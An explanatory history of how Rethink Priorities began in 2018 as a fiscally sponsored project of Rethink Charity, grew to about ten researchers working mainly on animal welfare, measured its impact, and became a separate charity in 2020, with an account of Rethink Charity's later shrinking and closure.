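# Rethink Priorities' start inside Rethink Charity and its separation, 2018 to 2020

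## What was Rethink Charity, and why did a research project start inside it?

Rethink Priorities is a research organization that looks for neglected ways of doing good in fields such as animal welfare, global health and artificial intelligence. Peter Hurford, who later changed his surname to Wildeford, and Marcus A. Davis started it in January 2018 as a project of Rethink Charity, a young charity with a handful of staff. In July 2020, Rethink Priorities became a separate charity in the United States.

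Rethink Charity and Rethink Priorities both came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and act on them. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *About CEA*, the Centre's founders came up with the movement's name in 2011, while setting up an umbrella organization for two other groups. One of them, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, incubated a reviewer of animal charities the next year, which later split off. The movement was therefore already familiar with starting a project inside a larger charity and later separating it.

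Cause prioritization is research into which problems, and which ways of working on them, should get money and time first. People in EA often use the term more narrowly, to mean only comparing problems. The EA Newsletter (2019), for example, described it as figuring out "which problems are most important to work on".

Under American tax law, a charity with 501(c)(3) status pays no income tax, and its donors can deduct their gifts. ProPublica's *Rethink Priorities* lists the permitted purposes, which include educational, charitable and scientific work and the prevention of cruelty to animals. A new project without this status can receive deductible gifts through fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity accepts money on the project's behalf. The sponsor often does the bookkeeping, payroll and tax filings too, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships*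 (2025).

*The Models*, a summary from a standard handbook on sponsorship, arranges its legal forms by how much financial independence the project has. Under Model A, which gives the least, the project has no legal existence of its own. The sponsor pays its bills, carries its liabilities and generally treats the project's paid staff as its own employees. Under Model C, the project is a separate organization, and the sponsor passes donations on to it as grants. Under both models, the money belongs to the sponsor when it arrives, and the sponsor has to keep control over its use. Northeastern University School of Law puts the usual fee at 10 to 15% for Model A and 4 to 9% for Model C, and warns that a Model A project's assets are at risk if the sponsor gets into financial trouble.

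### From .impact to Rethink Charity

Rethink Charity's older half was .impact, a volunteer group. In a review from around the start of 2016, Hurford recalled starting it with Ozzie Gooen in the summer of 2013 because EA gave people ways to use their money or careers but no way to use their spare time. A 2014 review found that the case for .impact rested almost entirely on what it might do later. Volunteers were scarcer than expected, and many projects people brought to its meetings never came to anything. The group then tried long online work sessions, followed by a small team with paid staff, whose leaders chose the projects. Hurford reported that work became much faster and more reliable. In 2016, its first year of raising money for operations, .impact had a budget of $67,000 from 25 donors.

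Hurford also wrote that .impact was open to incubating other teams, and it had already taken in Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC), which taught EA ideas, mainly to high-school students. Tee Barnett and Baxter Bullock had founded SHIC, and Barnett had earlier been communications manager at Charity Science, an EA fundraising charity. In a 2016 appeal for donations, *Help SHIC get off the ground*, published two years before Rethink Priorities existed, Tom Ash of .impact described SHIC as under the group's umbrella but "completely independent in funding, management, ability to split off".

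The two merged in May 2017. Barnett, who had become executive director of .impact a couple of months earlier, announced the new name and said the rebrand was meant to make the wider public curious about doing good. Bullock, who had founded SHIC with Barnett, continued to run it, now full-time, and took a growing part in running the merged organization. Hurford and Ash oversaw the change as board members.

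Accounts of who founded .impact and Rethink Charity differ slightly. Barnett named Ash and Hurford as the co-founders of .impact and left out Gooen. Later in 2017, Rethink Charity wrote that "two former employees of Charity Science" had founded it, one of them Bullock, while Hurford's 2018 biography lists him as a co-founder of Rethink Charity. The most likely explanation is that some people counted from the merger and others from the start of .impact.

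The most established of the merged charity's several projects was the Local Effective Altruism Network (LEAN), which started and supported local EA groups. It set up their websites and email addresses, paid for domain names, advised organizers and ran a mentoring programme. In *2017 LEAN Statement*, Richenda Herzig (2017) wrote that LEAN supported over 350 groups. That figure is weak evidence of how healthy the groups were. One reader replied that the local group they had found was "essentially dilapidated", and argued that nobody should start groups without making sure that someone would mentor and run them. LEAN's *Local Effective Altruism Network's new focus for 2019* (2019) listed just over 100 local groups around the world, though LEAN may have counted them differently.

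LEAN also built the EA Hub, an online directory where people in the movement could post a profile, record their donation plans and find a group nearby. By early 2016 it had more than 3,500 profiles. The EA Survey, which began in 2014, also came to Rethink Charity from .impact.

SHIC began with classes and student clubs and then moved to workshops. By March 2018 it had reached 285 students in eight schools around Vancouver, according to Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing 03/2018* (2018). (Rethink Charity later closed both SHIC and LEAN.)

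RC Forward, the newest of the projects, helped Canadians get tax benefits for donations to charities outside the Canadian system. Many of the charities that EA donors favour are not registered in Canada, so Canadians who give to them directly get no tax benefit. A registered Canadian charity can take the gift, issue a receipt and pass the money on. Charity Science had been doing this for charities recommended by GiveWell, which mostly evaluates global health programmes, and had moved more than CAD 600,000 in a year. When Charity Science's founders turned to other work in late 2017, Rethink Charity took over the service and added charities working on animal welfare and risks to the far future.

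Rethink Charity's managers were still deciding which of its varied projects to keep. In *Donor Briefing 09/2017* (2017), they told donors that they were cutting back .impact's independent volunteer projects, prioritizing SHIC and international regranting, and making LEAN's future depend on an assessment. *Donor Briefing 12/2017* (2018) then announced funding that would "roughly triple our capacities from 2017" and the upcoming launch of "a new independent project". The briefing did not name the project, but Rethink Priorities followed.

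### The founders and their reasons

Both founders, Hurford and Davis, knew the people at Rethink Charity well before they proposed a research project to them. Hurford worked full-time as a data scientist in Chicago. He sat on the boards of Rethink Charity, Charity Science and Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), and had written and reviewed research on cause prioritization since 2013. Davis had run the EA group in Chicago and then worked on LEAN. When Ash publicly introduced LEAN in November 2015, he thanked Davis for "many months of work", two of them alongside Ash in Vancouver, and listed Hurford as a board-level watchdog.

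In between, Davis had co-founded Charity Science Health, which texted parents in India reminders to have their children vaccinated. At the launch, Davis (2016, *Charity Science*) cited four randomized trials and two reviews in which reminders raised vaccination rates by 8.7 to 17.6 percentage points, and mentioned two small pilots that found no significant effect. GiveWell recommended a $200,000 grant for the first year, though it called the evidence for such reminders in developing countries limited.

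The founders, Wildeford and Davis, gave their fullest explanation of why they left this work in *Five Years of Rethink Priorities* (2023). They wrote that by 2017 they saw more value in research on how to choose between causes and interventions. They were convinced that farmed and wild animal welfare mattered a great deal, but did not know which ways of helping animals worked. They were also interested in "hits-based giving", in which a donor backs long shots in the hope that a few succeed enormously, but could see no empirical way to compare it with the safer returns of GiveWell's top charities. They planned to take the methods that had worked well in global health and apply them to neglected causes.

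This is a recollection, and in places it doesn't match the documents of the time. In it, they wrote that they had co-founded the vaccination charity, but the biographies of 2018 give that role to Davis alone. They also listed the risks of artificial intelligence among the causes they had meant to study, but the agenda they published in 2018 has no such item. The part about animals is much more accurate, since animal research was in the plan from the first day.

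Hurford and Davis explained in the comments under their announcement, after a reader asked, why they did not take research jobs instead. Hurford wanted to keep his day job and doubted that anyone would hire him for ten hours a week. Davis could have joined an existing organization but had decided against it. They had considered ACE and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, but wanted to explore freely while they were still unsure whose research agenda they agreed with. They also thought existing organizations published too slowly and with too little public discussion. Even if the project failed, it would give them a track record to show employers.

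Those are reasons for working on their own. The founders gave no separate reason for doing so inside Rethink Charity, but the circumstances suggest one. They were proposing an experiment that might be over within a year, so setting up a charity with its own tax status would have been a poor use of their time. Rethink Charity, which Hurford had helped to build, was used to hosting semi-independent teams and had just raised money to expand.

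The legal form of the arrangement is less clear. Wildeford and Davis wrote in 2023 that Rethink Charity had been "fiscally sponsoring us". But Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Rethink Charity* dates Rethink Charity's first sponsorship to 2020, and Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing 05/2020* (2020) describes sponsorship as a new line of business that staff were still exploring. Both accounts could be true if Rethink Charity regarded Rethink Priorities as one of its own programmes, which is roughly what Model A describes, and started counting sponsorships only when it took on outside projects. The directory also dates Rethink Charity's 501(c)(3) status to 2019, a year after the project began, but Rethink Charity was made up of several nonprofits in the United States and Canada, so that date may apply to only one of them.

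### The announcement of March 2018

The public launch came on 2 March 2018. Hurford and Davis (2018), in *Announcing Rethink Priorities*, promised "foundational research on neglected causes" that would be highly empirical and transparent. Davis would work on it full-time and Hurford part-time. The agenda had three items:

- learning to apply cost-effectiveness methods to uncertain fields, beginning with vaccines
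- research on interventions for animals, and on which of them to put first, beginning with campaigns that press companies to improve animal welfare
- helping LEAN and SHIC to gather evidence about how to build the EA movement

Only the third of these served the rest of Rethink Charity. Three pieces were already out: an estimate of the cost of developing a vaccine, an estimate of the cost of rolling one out, and a report on a visit to animal farms in rural Zambia.

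Most of the research principles concerned speed and choice of subject. The founders wanted to produce new findings as well as summaries, and to pick questions where they could make progress. They planned to break large topics into small publications, each published about a month after the research began, so that readers could respond early and later pieces could build on earlier ones to address the bigger questions. By their own later account, they kept to this pace in 2018 and 2019, then slowed down because mistakes mattered more once donors were relying on the answers.

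The other principles were about accountability. Hurford and Davis said they would follow up on all their research, partly through surveys of its influence. They committed to a six-month test phase, after which they would change course if necessary, and to shutting the project down completely if it had no "discernable impact within the first year". They did not define discernible impact or name anyone else to judge it. In 2023 they wrote that the principle still held, but conceded that they had tracked their impact in public less than they thought ideal.

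One skeptical reader asked whether the founders had consulted two research groups at Oxford, the Global Priorities Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, and pointed out that Hurford, LEAN and SHIC had no record of producing important ideas about prioritization. The founders replied that they had not talked to either group, that their approach was modestly different, and that they needed time to establish a record. They hoped that grantmakers such as Open Philanthropy and evaluators such as GiveWell and ACE would use the results.

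That exchange was based on the assumption that Rethink Priorities would do cause prioritization, and the EA Newsletter (2018) used the same term for the new work. The term fits broadly, because the second item on the agenda was partly about which animal interventions to prioritize, but it is misleading if taken narrowly. Hurford and Davis said they preferred finding new opportunities to making more ranked lists of existing ones, because they thought they had a better chance of noticing something that everyone else had missed. The ranking methods were uncertain, they expected little from refining them, and they doubted that they could convince anyone of a number one cause.

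The preference was still there in July 2023, when Wildeford explained in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session, that Rethink Priorities worked on many causes because building several good teams was easier than settling which cause should come first. In *Rethink Priorities 2025 Results, 2026 Plans, and Funding Needs*, Davis (2025) describes the founding differently, as a response to a shortage of the "rigorous comparative analysis" that donors need to allocate money well. The closest match in the 2018 agenda is its first item, the attempt to apply cost-effectiveness methods in fields where nobody had good numbers.

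## How did Rethink Priorities work and grow as a project of Rethink Charity?

Rethink Charity gave the new project a legal home and administrative help, and let its founders run it. Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing 02/2019* (2019) calls this "more of an incubation function", with as little managerial oversight as possible. Rethink Charity managed RC Forward, the service for Canadian donors, more closely because it had grown out of the charity's central operations.

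### Separate money, shared legal status

Donors supported Rethink Priorities by giving money to Rethink Charity and earmarking it for the project. Rethink Priorities kept its own budget, and in its *Our plans for 2019* (2018) Hurford and Davis promised to spend earmarked gifts only on their own research. Donors could restrict a gift further, for example to wild animal welfare. Such a restriction has no effect if the recipient moves its unrestricted money elsewhere in response, so the team budgeted for each project separately. It still preferred unrestricted gifts because they left it free to change its plans.

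By early 2019 Rethink Priorities did all of its own fundraising, while RC Forward and LEAN did only part of theirs. Rethink Priorities seems to have had more help at the start. In a commentary attached to Dullaghan's *RC Forward 2019 Cost Effectiveness and Project Review*, Rethink Charity's staff recalled giving Rethink Priorities fundraising support as well as "fiscal sponsorship and governance oversight". In March 2018 a reply under the launch announcement by Hurford and Davis mentioned talks with the Centre for Effective Altruism about extra funding to expand the project and to fill gaps in Rethink Charity's operations.

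According to the same 2020 commentary, the administrative help amounted to about half of one full-time job. At Rethink Charity's average salary of roughly $42,000, that comes to $21,000 a year, or about 5% of what Rethink Priorities spent in 2019. That is well below a sponsor's usual fee of 10 to 15%, but it excludes any share of the staff time spent running Rethink Charity as a whole.

In December 2018, Hurford and Davis called Rethink Priorities "an independent project." They must have meant that it was independent in daily practice, since it was not a separate legal organization. They chose the research, raised the money and decided how to spend it. A year later, Rethink Priorities (2019) wrote that it shared "operations staff and legal housing" with Rethink Charity, and it counted its researchers among the charity's employees. The founders' independence therefore depended on Rethink Charity,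 which remained legally responsible for their money.

None of these accounts names a sponsorship model, but the details fit Model A, in which the sponsor employs the project's staff.

Rethink Charity's managers liked the result. In *Donor Briefing 09/2018* (2018), they wrote that the project had needed "very little from RC beyond administrative assistance", and that they were hiring for LEAN in the hope of repeating the approach. Rethink Priorities' researchers still joined Rethink Charity's all-hands calls, and one senior researcher, David Moss, was also research director for the whole charity.

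### From two people to ten

Hurford and Davis were the only staff at the beginning of 2018. Moss, who studied moral psychology and already worked for Rethink Charity, joined next. The whole charity then paused expansion. According to Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing 06/2018* (2018), the managers wanted to see how each project performed in the first half of the year before committing to more growth.

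Rethink Priorities hired seven researchers in the autumn: Kim Cuddington, Derek Foster, Luisa Rodriguez, Saulius Šimčikas, Neil Dullaghan, Jason Schukraft and Daniela Waldhorn. They included an ecologist, a philosopher and a former GiveWell evaluator, and Waldhorn had worked for two animal charities. The team now had ten people, who worked remotely from many countries. Some worked part-time, including Hurford, who still had his job as a data scientist. In 2019 the ten people amounted to eight full-time equivalents (FTEs), a count of staff by hours worked.

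The first large grant, $85,000, had come in mid-2018 from the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which pools donations and lets its managers choose the recipients. Lewis Bollard, who then recommended the fund's grants, called it "more a bet on the people and their method than on specific projects" in EA Animal Welfare Fund's *June 2018* (2018). A new team of managers added $75,000 in EA Animal Welfare Fund's *December 2018* (2018) and recommended another $80,000, subject to checks, in EA Animal Welfare Fund's *March 2019* (2019). Both times they noted that Rethink Priorities had a limited record in animal advocacy research and that they were betting on its team and strategy.

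Open Philanthropy joined them in March 2019 with a grant of $200,000 over two years, with Bollard as the investigator (Open Philanthropy, *Rethink Priorities — Farm Animal Welfare Research*, 2019). Bollard was behind $285,000 of the $440,000 that these two funders had put forward by then. In January 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended another $910,000 over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities — Farm Animal Welfare Research (2020)* (2020).

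In December 2018, the founders published a 2019 budget of about $447,000. They had raised about $153,000 and were seeking the other $294,000. They spent about $400,000 that year, or $50,000 per FTE, so they must have found most of the money. They still described themselves as heavily short of funds, and estimated a gap of $1.79 million through the end of 2021. Part of that money would let Hurford leave the data science job and help run the organization full-time. When a reader asked in December 2019 why Rethink Priorities seemed shorter of money than other EA research groups, Rethink Priorities attributed this to the previous year's expansion.

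### What the researchers studied

The vaccine study came first and served partly as practice. Its cost estimates preceded the launch, and the founders published analyses of the benefits and cost-effectiveness by June 2018. They said the work had taught them about making such estimates under high uncertainty. They also started the PriorityWiki, a collection of summaries of existing research on cause prioritization. The magazine *Fast Company* covered the wiki.

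Most of the other early work was about animals, and the largest project was a study of whether invertebrates are sentient, meaning capable of experiences such as pain. The researchers followed a method from a 2017 report by Luke Muehlhauser. They chose a set of taxa (groups of related animals) and a list of features that might indicate consciousness, then searched the scientific literature for evidence of each feature in each group. By December 2018 they had covered more than 15 kinds of animal and more than 40 features. The finished table had 18 taxa and 53 features.

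A table like this organizes the evidence, but someone still has to decide how much each feature counts. The team published a three-part analysis of the features to help with that, and then a case for treating invertebrate welfare as a cause in its own right. Because of the work, one staff member gave up shrimp and another put nets over the windows to keep insects away from the cats.

Rethink Priorities acted on a promise from its launch by researching corporate campaigns. Animal groups had persuaded many companies to pledge better conditions for chickens, such as cage-free housing, and donors were paying for more of these campaigns. The researchers first examined whether companies were likely to keep their pledges, using the results so far, the history of other movements and conversations with advocates. They then estimated how cost-effective the chicken campaigns were. Rethink Charity's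 *Donor Briefing 09/2019* (2019) also lists a follow-up that broke down the campaigns' progress by country and region.

The nuclear war series was the main project outside animal welfare. Rodriguez wrote it, with the researcher Carl Shulman supervising. Rodriguez first examined which nuclear wars would do the most expected harm, taking into account how likely each one is. Four more posts examined a war between the United States and Russia: whether each side's weapons would survive a first strike, how many people the explosions would kill, how severe the nuclear winter would be, and how likely such a war was.

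Rethink Priorities published 48 pieces in 2019, among them its analyses of the EA Survey, and spent 80% of its time on farmed and wild animals. The founders said they chose this focus because animal welfare was important, neglected and "uniquely tractable", and because their team was suited to it. All five grants from the Animal Welfare Fund and Open Philanthropy were for research on animals. But the founders had put animals on the agenda before any of this money arrived, so the grants more likely reinforced their preference than created it.

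Rethink Priorities published nearly all its work as posts on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. It chose the Forum because the people its researchers most wanted to influence read it, and because few readers click through to a separate report. The team saw academic publication as slow and of unclear value. One researcher thought this left a gap, and wrote that they often worried about "making dumb mistakes, or just reinventing the wheel" for lack of academic contacts. A colleague who ran empirical studies disagreed, saying that outside academics had reviewed those studies extensively.

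### Evaluating projects with Rethink Charity, and for it

Rethink Priorities and the leaders of Rethink Charity also ran an experiment called Rethink Grants. It assessed proposals for new projects, helped applicants plan and referred promising projects to grantmakers, but gave no money itself. Tee Barnett of Rethink Charity worked on the first evaluation with Hurford, Davis, Moss, Foster and Rodriguez.

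The first applicant was Donational, an online giving platform, which wanted $100,000 to recruit volunteers who would encourage their colleagues at work to donate. Rethink Grants scored the proposal from 1 to 3 on five criteria:

| Criterion | Score |
|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 |
| Strength of the team | 2 |
| Indirect benefits | 3 |
| Indirect harms (a low score means more potential harm) | 1 |
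| Acceptability under different moral views | 2 |

A plain average would be 1.8, but the evaluators gave most of the weight to cost-effectiveness and arrived at 1.27. Their model predicted about $2 in donations for every dollar spent on the programme. They wanted at least $3, and comparable organizations reported $10 or more. They rejected the full programme but recommended a pilot of up to $40,000, arguing that the estimate was so uncertain that a small trial would be worth far more than it cost.

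Unlike Donational, an outside applicant, RC Forward belonged to the same charity as the people who evaluated it. In May 2019 Dullaghan, one of the seven new researchers, estimated how much good the service had done in 2018. Dullaghan took the donations that passed through RC Forward, subtracted what the donors would probably have given to the same charities anyway, and divided the difference by the service's costs. RC Forward (2019) then told readers that money spent on the service did 3 to 55 times as much good as money given directly to its partner charities. The best guess for 2018 was $13 in extra donations for each dollar spent. In the update for 2019, Dullaghan lowered it to $6, with a likely range of $4 to $10.

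A note on the update says that both analyses were independent and that the RC Forward team only supplied data and answered questions. The analyses were less independent than this suggests. Dullaghan's employer was legally part of Rethink Charity and relied on it for administration. Moss, who oversaw both analyses, had been research director for the whole charity. Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing 06/2019* (2019) said that RC Forward and Rethink Priorities had "jointly published" the first analysis, and several of the guesses in its model came from Rethink Charity's staff. The charity also stood to benefit from a high estimate, since it was asking donors to pay for the service.

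There is little sign that the conflict of interest biased the results. The best guess of RC Forward's cost-effectiveness fell by more than half in a year, because costs had risen and two very large cryptocurrency donations did not recur. Rethink Charity's staff added a note that Dullaghan had counted the whole charity's budget, which made RC Forward look less cost-effective than counting only its own costs would have. Still, the estimate depended heavily on a judgement about what donors would have done without the service, which nobody could observe, so an evaluator from outside the charity would have been more convincing.

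### Did decision-makers use the research?

In March 2018 the founders promised to close the project if it had no discernible impact within a year. Their goal for 2019 was for at least four people or institutions that each granted $50,000 or more that year to cite the research as a factor in their decisions. But they didn't publish their first formal survey of the project's impact until November 2019, when the staff had grown from two to ten.

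Dullaghan (2019) contacted 110 funders and other decision-makers for that survey, *Rethink Priorities Impact Survey*, and 47 replied. Twenty-seven of them (57%) said the research had changed their beliefs, most often the work on the EA Survey and on invertebrates. It had less effect on their actions. They reported seven donations that the research had influenced, 13 cases where it had prompted or changed their own research, and 22 other actions, mostly unexplained. It had influenced no hiring decisions, and nobody had started a charity because of it.

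It is unknown whether the team met its goal of four grantmakers. The survey counted seven donations, but it didn't ask how large they were, and one respondent could account for several. Rethink Priorities' review of the year doesn't mention the goal. Rodriguez understood that several EA funders had used the nuclear models in their own prioritization work, and Open Philanthropy returned with its much larger grant two months after the survey. Both are encouraging, but neither shows a grantmaker citing the research as a reason for funding someone else, which the goal required.

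Dullaghan warned readers not to take the precise figures too seriously, because the sample was small and some respondents mattered much more than others. Another reason for caution is that five people said they had heard of Rethink Priorities' work on climate change, a decoy that Dullaghan had put on the list. Dullaghan thought they had simply made a mistake, but five mistakes is a large number compared with seven donations.

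The ratings of usefulness are also hard to interpret. Max Daniel of the Future of Humanity Institute rated the nuclear series only "somewhat useful", but commented that its quality seemed very high and that his rating mainly reflected that he didn't expect to work on nuclear security. The PriorityWiki did badly however the ratings are interpreted, since only one of the five people who rated it found it useful. The Donational evaluation and the RC Forward analysis also had few readers, and neither changed what any respondent did.

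The report on corporate pledges came closest to producing a new charity. Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that helps people found charities, cited it when choosing its top ideas. One of these was to get more companies to keep their cage-free promises, but nobody took it up.

In the staff's public Q&A that December, a former animal advocate argued that research of this kind had rarely changed what charities did. For example, groups had largely given up handing out vegan leaflets before studies showed that leafleting did little. The advocate suggested that the money might have done more good in direct campaigning. A researcher replied that the order of events was an accident, and that earlier studies could have saved the groups some wasted effort. The researcher agreed that animal welfare research had not had much impact so far, but thought it was too early to give up on the field, since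 a few big successes might justify many failures.

The researcher also said that the team regularly asked animal charities which research they would find useful, but admitted to having pursued none of their suggestions because they did not seem tractable. According to another answer, one of the main things holding the organization back, besides money, was a limited understanding of how research influences decision-makers. In their 2023 retrospective, founders Wildeford and Davis similarly wrote that their biggest early mistake was starting projects without a credible plan for who would benefit from the results and how to influence those people's decisions.

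## Why did Rethink Priorities leave, and what became of both organizations?

On 2 December 2019, Hurford and Davis told donors in their annual report that Rethink Priorities would leave Rethink Charity and become a separate charity. They had only just begun the process and expected it to take another six to twelve months.

### The reasons

Rethink Priorities left Rethink Charity mainly because it had grown. According to Rethink Priorities, sharing operations staff and a legal entity made sense for a team of two or three, but less so as the project took up more of Rethink Charity's staff and budget. The founders also said that a separate charity could accept donations more easily, that the split would reduce the workload of Rethink Charity's operations staff, and that both organizations wanted the project to be fully independent.

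Rethink Charity's tax filings give a rough idea of how large a part of it Rethink Priorities had become. Grantable, which compiles American charities' returns, lists $976,126 in expenses for Rethink Charity in 2019. Rethink Priorities spent about $400,000 that year, which would be 41% of the total. But $481,927 of Rethink Charity's expenses were grants to other organizations, and much of that was probably donors' money being passed on to charities they had chosen. Without the grants, Rethink Priorities' share rises to about 81%.

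The higher figure better measures the burden on shared staff, but it is probably too high. The return has no separate line for Rethink Priorities, and it covers only the American charity. Rethink Charity also had a Canadian arm, which had its own costs and may have paid some of Rethink Priorities' expenses. Even so, Rethink Priorities, which began with two people, had probably become the largest part of Rethink Charity.

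Leaving also protected Rethink Priorities' money from any financial trouble at Rethink Charity, though neither organization gave this as a reason. Rethink Charity later acknowledged "periods of financial uncertainty" during these years but did not say exactly when they occurred.

Rethink Charity described the separation more warmly, calling it a "graduation" in its May 2020 briefing and saying it was excited about what the project would do next. That description fits the founders' account that the project had outgrown its host. In 2022, Rethink Charity listed the incubation of Rethink Priorities among the achievements of its departing executive director, Baxter Bullock. But the separation was also part of Rethink Charity's move towards doing fewer things. In the 2020 briefing, it named the separation as one of its three main tasks since the start of that year, along with closing some projects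 and putting its donation service on a firmer footing.

There is no dispute on record.

### Four dates for one separation

The new charity legally existed before it began operating. According to Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes tax returns, it was formed in 2019 and ended that year with one dollar in assets and no income or spending. The list of returns on Rethink Priorities' *Transparency* page begins with a 2019 Form 990-EZ, the short form for small charities.

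Meanwhile, the founders were building a staff that could operate without Rethink Charity. By December 2019, Rethink Priorities had secured a grant to cover half of Hurford's salary for the next two years. Hurford left the data science job and became full-time co-executive director in March 2020. Abraham Rowe joined as director of operations in May.

The accounts of when the separation happened differ by several months:

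- The tax return dates the organization to 2019, when the founders formed the legal entity.
- The auditors' figures start on 12 May 2020, which they call the organization's inception.
- Rethink Priorities' *Financial Statements & Independent Auditor’s Report* also puts the start of independent operation in "the spring of 2020", when the tax authorities granted tax-exempt status.
- Rethink Priorities (2020), in its review of that year, told donors that it had been its own charity, with a board, "as of July 2020".

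These dates mark different steps, so they can all be right. In December 2019, the founders said the process would be complete once they had legally moved all operations to the new organization. They probably finished that move in July.

The spending figures support a July switch. Rethink Priorities expected to spend about $833,000 in 2020. The new charity's accounts cover $485,215 of that, so the other $348,000 or so must have gone through Rethink Charity. If the switch came in mid-May, average spending fell from about $79,000 a month before it to $64,000 a month after it. If it came at the start of July, spending rose from about $58,000 a month to $81,000, which is much more plausible because the team was hiring that year. The calculation is rough because the $833,000 was a forecast from November, but it suggests that salaries and other bills moved over in the summer. With either date, the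 founders kept to their estimate of six to twelve months or finished slightly early.

Rethink Charity made three grants to Rethink Priorities between 2020 and 2023, totaling $1,258,285, according to Grantable. The last was for $8,285. The other $1.25 million probably consisted largely of gifts that donors had made to Rethink Charity for Rethink Priorities. These may have included Open Philanthropy's large grant of January 2020, which came before Rethink Priorities had tax-exempt status.

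### A board and an operations team

The first board had five members:

- Marcus A. Davis, co-executive director of Rethink Priorities
- Vicky Bond, managing director of The Humane League UK, an animal charity
- Ozzie Gooen, co-founder of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute
- Luisa Rodriguez, a research fellow at the Forethought Foundation
- Cameron Meyer Shorb, deputy director of Wild Animal Initiative, which works on the welfare of wild animals

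Rethink Charity's filings from 2019 to 2021 list Hurford as president, so until then one of the project's two leaders had also been a senior officer of the charity that oversaw it. Four of the new board's five members did not work for Rethink Priorities, and Hurford had no seat.

The return for 2020 lists those four as independent, which under the tax rules mostly means that the charity did not pay them and had no significant business with them or their families. But all four had some connection to Rethink Priorities or its work. Gooen had started .impact with Hurford in 2013 and also sat on Rethink Charity's board. Rodriguez had written the nuclear war series and had left the staff only a few months earlier. Bond and Meyer Shorb helped run the kind of charity that Rethink Priorities hoped to influence, and in 2020 Rethink Priorities carried out polls and surveys for The Humane League.

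Such a board knows the work well, but it may be slow to challenge the people who do it. As a safeguard, the charity asked board members to declare their conflicts of interest each year. According to the tax return, members with a conflict in a particular decision "typically recuse themselves". The board also received the return before the charity filed it. The charity set everyone's pay, including the executives', using a formula based on experience, tenure and job title.

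After the separation, Rethink Priorities also had to pay for services that Rethink Charity used to provide. By November 2020, three of its 13 full-time equivalents worked in operations, compared with the half a position that Rethink Charity had provided. By the end of its first year, the new charity had spent $24,208 on outside payroll and benefits administration, more than that half position would have cost for twelve months. Much of the increase came from growth, since a team of 16 people in several countries needs more administration whether or not it is independent. The separation didn't save Rethink Priorities money on overheads, and the founders had never said it would.

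The new charity ended 2020 with assets of $1,680,135 and no debts. Donors had restricted $770,644 of this, mostly to research on farmed animals. The charity had also earned $36,247 from polling, analysis and short consulting jobs for other charities.

### What Rethink Charity gave up

Rethink Charity had begun to shrink before the announcement. On 7 March 2019, Catherine Low, who worked on its schools programme, SHIC, announced that SHIC would suspend its outreach. Rethink Charity later wrote that it wound SHIC down when continuing "no longer made sense".

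LEAN, the network for local groups, withdrew from its original work in the same month, explaining that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was now doing much of it. CEA had started making grants of $5,000 to $100,000 to people who built up local communities, was running retreats for group leaders, and had expanded its groups team from one person to three. LEAN had long argued for such an investment and didn't want to duplicate it. It handed CEA the newsletter for groups, the day-to-day advice to organizers, and the moderation of their online discussions.

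LEAN had some evidence that this kind of support mattered. Its 2017 survey found that the median group had ten members and was less than two years old. About a third of organizers thought their group would probably not survive if they stepped down, and many wanted more personal guidance. A larger organization with money to give away was better able to provide that guidance.

LEAN kept two activities, technology and research on the EA movement, and CEA gave it $50,000 towards them. At the time it was running 17 custom websites for local groups and paying for 64 domain names. When a reader asked why it was phasing out a service that organizers valued, LEAN replied that it wasn't, although it had said in its announcement that it expected the technology to pass to CEA or to the groups themselves. Meanwhile, LEAN's survey work increasingly overlapped with that of Rethink Priorities.

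The EA Hub, the movement's online directory, lasted longer. LEAN rebuilt it from scratch and relaunched it in April 2019 with a map of people and groups. By May 2020 Rethink Charity was hosting it with CEA's support, and the Hub's guides had become the main collection for group organizers. Low managed those guides for Rethink Charity during 2019, then became a contractor for CEA. By 2024 the EA Forum's topic page on Rethink Charity listed the Hub, LEAN and SHIC as past projects.

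### Rethink Charity turns to moving money

As Rethink Charity gave up these projects, it concentrated on helping other organizations receive donations. RC Forward, its service for Canadian donors, started keeping 4% of most gifts to cover its costs, with exceptions such as gifts for Covid relief. Staff also worked with EA Giving Tuesday, a volunteer effort that helped donors get their gifts matched by Facebook.

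The other part of the plan was to charge for fiscal sponsorship, which Rethink Priorities was just then ceasing to need. Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing Giving Season 2020* (2020) announced that the service was open to applicants. It put the annual cost of running Rethink Charity and RC Forward at $225,000. That was little more than a quarter of what Rethink Priorities spent in 2020.

Sponsorship grew quickly. Cause IQ, another compiler of tax filings, reports that Rethink Charity sponsored 12 projects in 2022 and processed $3.4 million for them. Most were under Model C, so they were separate organizations. Rethink Charity earned $115,763 from its services that year. Even if all of that came from sponsorship, it was only about 3% of the money processed, below the usual minimum fee of 4%.

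The team shrank "significantly and unexpectedly" in 2022, according to Rethink Charity, and Bullock left the staff after five years. Megan Jamer ran the organization from July to November, and SoonKhen OwYong, a former software engineer who had joined in May, became executive director. In October the staff and board decided to end the sponsorship programme. Rethink Charity said other sponsors could now do the job as well or better for a similar price, and named three, including Rethink Priorities.

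That explanation is believable, but it leaves out the loss of staff, which must have made a dozen sponsored projects hard to manage. Rethink Charity (2022) gave a fuller account when it announced its new strategy. It had three staff left, all in British Columbia, and would work only on RC Forward, which had passed on more than CAD 18 million since 2017. EA Giving Tuesday went to Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity.

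The American charity closed the following year. It began 2023 with $1.2 million in cash and gave away about that much, including $527,325 for AI safety work at the organization Nonlinear and the final $8,285 to Rethink Priorities. According to Civic Intelligence, it ended the year with no assets and marked its return as final. RC Forward continued, taking in Canadian donations through a separate body, the Rethink Charity Foundation. In March 2024 the EA Forum's page still described RC Forward as Rethink Charity's current focus.

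### Rethink Priorities after July 2020

Rethink Priorities had 16 staff when it reported on its first months of independence. It had hired five researchers that year, three of them to restart the work on humanity's long-term future that had lapsed when Rodriguez left. Animal research still took 72% of its time, down from 80% in 2019. The founders said money was again the main constraint. More than 350 people had applied for a research job, and the founders had turned away many good candidates. They thought their work outside animal welfare depended too heavily on EA Funds, the family of pooled funds that includes the Animal Welfare Fund.

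Over the next three years, that constraint loosened a great deal. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the tax returns of the two American charities.
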